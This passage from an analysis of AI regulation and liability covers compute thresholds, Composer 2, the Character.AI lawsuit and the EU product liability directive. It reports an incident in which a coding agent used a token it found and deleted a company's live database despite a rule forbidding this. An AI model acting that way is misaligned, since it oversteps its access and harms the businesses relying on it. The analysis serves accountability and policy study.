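| EU: modifier becomes a provider | 2.0 × 10²⁴ (a third of the base) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ (Cursor's training) | Nine times over |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ (total) | More than twice over |
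| US states: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ (total) | Less than a quarter of the way |

These results would hold despite fairly large errors. Even without counting the base, Cursor's own training passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold unless the base made up more than about 37% of the total. It would reach the American threshold only if the base made up less than 6%. The biggest uncertainty is what Cursor meant by a "quarter". It may have counted chip time or cost instead of operations, and it used some of its computing to have the model attempt coding problems, which takes fewer operations per token than learning from the attempts.

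On these figures, Cursor would be the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. It would have had to evaluate the model and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold. Moonshot's base model was below the threshold, so Moonshot may have had neither duty.

Cursor could reply that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, because the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. But the Commission counts code as text, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions answering questions and writing plans among the model's common uses. Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is not among the most advanced models. That would be harder to argue because Cursor advertised the model as "frontier-level", and Cursor's duties would continue while the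 Commission considered the argument.

All of this is an estimate from public figures, not a legal finding. The Act lets providers give their evaluations to regulators without publishing them, so the lack of published safety tests does not show that Cursor broke the law.

Neither Moonshot nor Cursor would have had duties under the three US state laws for this model. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor does not change that. Cursor's revenue now counts together with SpaceX's, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

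### Who falls outside

The table shows who has the duties for a model in the most common arrangements. It leaves out the EU's rules for high-risk products.

| What the integrator does | EU model rules | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses a hosted model | Supplier | Supplier, if it is a frontier model |
| Trains an open-weight model a little further | Original developer | Original developer, if it is a frontier model |
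| Trains it with more than a third of the original computing | Integrator, for its changes | Integrator, if its own training passes 10²⁶ |
| Has a model developed and sells it under its own name | Integrator | Whoever trained it or started the training, if it is a frontier model |

The third American entry is uncertain. All three laws count the computing used in both the original training run and any later training when they measure a model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used the threshold amount of computing, so a company that lightly modifies somebody else's frontier model appears to fall outside. The Illinois definition is shorter and makes it easier to argue that such a company is covered.

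A company could also stay below the American threshold through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a frontier model. The laws count the computing used to train the student but do not mention the computing used to train the frontier model. The company could therefore gain some of the frontier model's abilities without taking on any of its developer's duties under these laws.

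Most integrators are in the first two rows. HubSpot and Salesforce, for example, build agents on other companies' models. For those products, the state laws would impose no duties on them, and EU law would require them to test mainly when a customer's use was high-risk.

These rules could also influence make-or-buy decisions. A company that wants to avoid a systemic-risk evaluation in the EU has a reason to buy a large model and keep its further training under a third of the compute used to train the original. Cursor exceeded that threshold by so much that the rule evidently did not deter it.

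### Whether integrators should have duties too

California's legislators said they covered only the largest developers in order to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might need a separate law later.

There is a good economic case for binding large developers. By Barzel's reasoning, a supplier should test once for the dangers that concern all its customers, and few integrators could run those tests competently. A regulator can also get to know a dozen large developers well, but not the thousands of companies that build on their models. Training compute is a practical trigger because developers plan how much they will use, so they know before training begins whether the rules will apply.

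Composer 2 shows the weakness of a threshold based on training compute. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, by 61.3% to 58.2%, but was trained with less than a quarter of the compute that would bring it under the American laws. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous abilities will fall below any fixed threshold.

The bigger objection is that a supplier can't find faults in a product it has never seen, such as refusals that weaken once an integrator adds tools. Only the integrator can test for these faults before release, and these laws mostly don't require it to. Market pressure hasn't made up for this either. In the AI Agent Index's survey, none of the 15 products built on another company's model came with published safety tests of the agent itself.

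Cartagena and Teixeira did this kind of testing cheaply, so cost is a poor reason to exempt integrators from it. The harder problem is deciding who counts as an integrator. A broad definition would include every shop with a chatbot on its website, and the regulator would receive thousands of forms it had no time to read.

A narrower duty could apply to products that take actions a user can't easily undo, such as deleting files or sending money. The law could require their makers to name the base model, test whether it still refuses harmful requests with the tools attached, and report serious faults to the model's supplier. The supplier would then have to warn its other customers. The supplier would also remain responsible for dangerous-capability tests, unless the product's maker had retrained the model as heavily as Cursor did. This duty would still not cover some harmful products, including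 image generators like Grok's, which need rules on what they produce.

### Restricting what companies may buy

A government could also regulate the choice of supplier, for instance by barring its contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. A useful side effect is that, to comply, contractors would have to find out which base model each of their AI tools uses, which Composer 2's first customers could not have learned from Cursor's launch announcement. The ban might also protect against hidden triggers, which standard tests can miss.

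The supplier's nationality is weak evidence of whether anyone has tested the finished product. A contractor that replaced Kimi with an American open-weight model, retrained it and gave it access to a government database would comply with the ban even if it ran no refusal tests.

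## Who is liable when a product built on another company's model causes harm

AI safety laws mostly require companies to act before anything goes wrong, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. Liability can also encourage testing, because a company that expects to pay for a fault has a reason to look for it. But when a product is built on a bought model, the company that pays may not be the one that could have found the fault.

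### The case against Character.AI and Google

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with AI characters, many based on fiction. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024 (ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*). That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

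Google did not sell the app, but Garcia alleged that the model behind it "was invented and initially built at Google". Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order on whether the case could go ahead. In that account, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and started Character Technologies.

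Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing in May 2023, in return for a loan note it could convert into shares. In August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders. On this account, Google first supplied the technology and later became a customer for it.

Garcia also alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. If so, Google's review stopped a risky product only while the people building it worked at Google.

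The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let every claim proceed except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful, but courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway therefore separated what the characters said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia could pursue claims over design choices, such as failing to check users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms. The companies also argued that the right to free speech barred the claims, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

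Conway allowed two main theories against Google. One was that Google had made a component part of the app. The other was that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its chatbot models, and she thought this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

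The second theory, aiding and abetting, could discourage testing because it requires more than carelessly failing to learn of a danger. A supplier that never studies its model is therefore safer from this claim than one that does. Ignorance does not protect a supplier in the same way against claims about defective parts.

The judge had not found anyone liable. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could plausibly support a claim, so Garcia had not yet had to prove that any of Google's technology was in the app. Google said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it" (The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025)).

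No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case, because Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much the alleged supplier paid. Other judges are free to disagree with Conway's reasoning.

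### The American rule for component makers

Conway applied a rule that Florida shares with many other states. The maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

- the component was itself defective and caused the harm
- the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm

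A company that sells a part that isn't defective and doesn't help design the finished product is not responsible for what others build with it. Conway contrasted Google with a company that had worked with the carmaker Saturn on designing its car seats. A court had found that this work was not substantial participation, because makers design most components to work inside a finished product. Garcia alleged that Google had done more, including contributing AI technology and intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

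Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Liability for supplying chips seems a stretch, because many AI companies rent computing power and the supplier doesn't normally decide how a chatbot talks to teenagers. A court that had heard the evidence might have wanted proof that Google helped design the app.

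Suppose a company sells an assistant that controls home heating. On a freezing night the assistant turns the heating off, and an elderly customer ends up in hospital.

If the company uses a hosted model that often mistakes "turn it down a little" for "turn it off", the model is a defective component and its supplier may be liable. But the harness might instead report a room temperature of 60°F as just "60". A model that assumes Celsius would reasonably turn the heating off. The fault is then in the integration, and the supplier is liable only if it participated substantially in that integration. Publishing instructions for its API probably would not count, but sending engineers to help design the heating controls might. Unfortunately, this means a supplier that helps to test the harness could look more involved than one that does not.

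An open-weight developer's liability is less clear. Judge Conway wrote that if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. An open-weight developer could cite that passage, but the injured customer could reply that the product contains the developer's actual weights, not just similar technology.

The customer would also have to show that the fault was in the original model and not in the integrator's further training. Open weights make this easier to investigate because an expert can give both models the same instruction. If only the modified model turns the heating off, the further training is the likely cause.

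Distillation gives the customer the weakest claim against the original developer, because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. Conway cited an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs had copied a brand's label. Their use of the same words did not make the brand's owner a supplier of a component. A developer whose outputs somebody copied without permission could likewise argue that it had supplied no component. Google would find this harder to argue about Apple's models, because it agreed to the collaboration and may have helped with the training.

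All of this assumes that a court would treat the assistant as a product, but American courts are split on whether apps and online platforms are products.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so some of the American argument over whether words count as a product may continue in Europe.

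The heating company is the manufacturer of its assistant and is liable for any defective component it built in, including a model it cannot inspect. The model's supplier is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. Liability is then joint and several, which means the injured customer can demand the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can then try to recover money from the other. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the heating company's instructions, as it did in the Fahrenheit example.

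If the heating company lets the supplier update a hosted model after the sale, the company also remains liable for defects that the updates introduce, even if it had no chance to test them. An integrator therefore has good reason to negotiate for advance notice of updates.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then sells it, becomes a manufacturer of that product. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and if it also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

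Because this test is based on danger, not on computing power like the AI Act's one-third guideline, fine-tuning a model on just ten harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did, might make someone a manufacturer.

An integrator that sells under its own name already counts as a manufacturer, so the rule on modification may matter more to the original developer. A developer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after it released the model. It loses that defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, which includes modifications by others that it authorised. Open-weight licences typically let anyone modify the model, and courts will have to decide whether such general permission counts as authorisation.

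The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the heating company uses such a model, it is liable for the model's defects and the developer is not. A nonprofit's model would usually be exempt, but a free model from a large company might not be, because a business can give software away as part of its commercial activity.

The table shows who would probably be liable to the injured customer. The entries for open-weight and distilled models are the least certain, because no court has yet applied the directive to them.

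| How the heating company got its model | Heating company | Original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed a hosted model | Liable | Liable if the model was defective, unless the assistant's design caused the defect |
| Retrained an open-weight model from a commercial developer | Liable | Liable for defects already in the weights; unclear for later ones |
| Used an open-weight model from a non-commercial developer | Liable, including for the original model's defects | Not liable |
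| Distilled another company's model | Liable | Probably not, unless a court treats the outputs as a component |

The directive also addresses how hard it is to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Once the customer has a plausible case, a court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption, which is much easier with good test records.

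A company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but the European Union judges this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. An integrator therefore can't excuse a missed fault by saying that it employed no experts on models. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so telling integrators to add safeguards would not by itself protect a supplier whose model was defective.

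The biggest limitation is the range of harms. The directive compensates people, not companies, for:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they used it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes

Harm like that in Garcia's case would qualify, but a business's loss of its database would not. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't qualify by themselves either, though victims may have claims under other laws. EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive a proposal for separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

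### How PocketOS lost its database

The deleted database in this reference's first example was hypothetical, but a very similar accident happened in 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

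PocketOS's founder described the accident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it had a problem with login credentials. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data.

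| Company | Its part of the system | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The project and its files | Stored a token powerful enough to delete live data where the agent could find it |
| Cursor | The harness | Its rule against unrequested destructive commands did not stop the agent |
| Anthropic | The model | By its own account, guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment |
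| Railway | Hosting | Deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation |

The model's account of itself is weak evidence, because it wrote the explanation afterwards, when Crane asked for one. Railway's records are more useful.

Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He pointed out that he had used one of the most expensive models available and had given it explicit safety rules. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane himself.

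Railway accepted part of the blame. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but that the older interface the agent used gave them no time to do so. Crane said that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagreed, saying that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

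Railway also restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, using disaster backups it kept at another site (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026)). Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, and had gone back to a three-month-old backup. After restoring the data, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

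That repair could not undo the disruption to rental businesses over the weekend. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent Saturday helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Testing might have prevented the database deletion, but nobody had tested this agent with the Railway interface it used. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion should have been impossible and that "We have evals for this." Railway does continuously test its own AI assistant, which holds destructive actions for the user to review. But the agent that deleted the database was another company's, and it used an interface that Railway had built for scripts.

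PocketOS could not have used the new EU rules even if it had been in Europe, because it is a company and the data was for professional use. American courts tend to leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contracts. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but any claim would probably depend on the terms PocketOS accepted when it signed up with Cursor and Railway.

### How contracts move the loss

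Companies divide liability mainly through three kinds of contract terms. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. A cap limits the total that one company can owe the other. A usage policy lists what the customer may and may not do with the model, and a customer that breaks it may lose its account or its indemnity.

For example, suppose the heating company pays its model supplier €100,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the supplier's model is defective and the injured customer wins €2 million from the heating company, the company can recover only €100,000 from the supplier and bears the other 95% of the loss.

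If the customer sues the supplier instead, the cap doesn't protect the supplier, because EU law does not let companies limit by contract what they owe an injured person. But the contract might also require the heating company to indemnify the supplier against claims about its product. If that term is enforceable under national law, the supplier pays the customer €2 million and can then recover it from the heating company.

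An indemnity can also protect the integrator. A supplier confident in its tests could promise to cover claims for harm caused by the model. By Barzel's reasoning about warranties, suppliers should be more willing to do this for models they host.

A liability cap reduces the supplier's incentive to test. Under the formula in the earlier example of shared harm, a supplier that has one customer and bears 5% of the loss would stop testing while a fault still had a 20% chance of escaping. With twenty such customers, it would keep testing until that chance fell to 1%, so caps weaken this incentive most when a supplier has few customers or builds something special for one of them.

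Under an EU exception for small software companies, an integrator can agree in advance not to recover anything from such a supplier if its component turns out to be defective. This may help a startup that sells safety filters win a large customer, but the startup then has less to lose if its filter doesn't work.

Companies also use contracts to make users bear losses from their products. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from its AI agent. The new directive does not prevent this, because it does not cover financial losses. Companies can also use usage policies to shift blame to users, as the company behind Grok did when it blamed users for breaking its terms.

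### Whether liability reaches the company best able to test

The EU's rules fit Barzel's division of testing between supplier and integrator quite well. The supplier and the integrator are both liable for a defective model, but the supplier is exempt if the product's design was at fault. The American component rule divides responsibility similarly, but it is less clear whether it applies to software.

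Joint liability has another advantage when the integrator is small. If the heating company goes bankrupt, the injured customer can still collect the full €2 million from the model's supplier. The supplier's indemnity from the bankrupt company is then worth very little, so suppliers have a reason to find out whether their smaller customers test their products.

The liability rule works less well for open-weight models. A non-commercial developer is exempt, so all the liability falls on the companies that use its model, even though the developer may be the only one with the skill to find a dangerous fault. The exemption is defensible because making such developers liable might stop them from releasing models. But it means an integrator should do more of its own testing when it chooses a free model.

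People who never used the product can also claim under the EU directive, which matters for image generators because they can harm anyone whose photograph is online. But a woman whose picture Grok had altered would need to show a medically recognised injury, because an invasion of privacy is not enough.

In the PocketOS case, a 48-hour delay on deletions was probably the cheapest safeguard, and it would have worked with any model or harness the customer had chosen. Railway added the delay within days, before any court had considered whether Railway was liable. Crane's public complaint probably influenced that decision more than the law did, but a less embarrassing accident might not have led to any change.

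Liability is least effective at deterring very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A small integrator whose product could cause €1 billion of damage has little more reason to test than one whose product could cause just enough damage to bankrupt it. Requiring insurance would help if insurers looked at test results before setting their prices.

Companies also learn little from cases that end privately. Under the new directive, EU countries will have to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. A case that settles before judgment, as Garcia's did, would not appear there.
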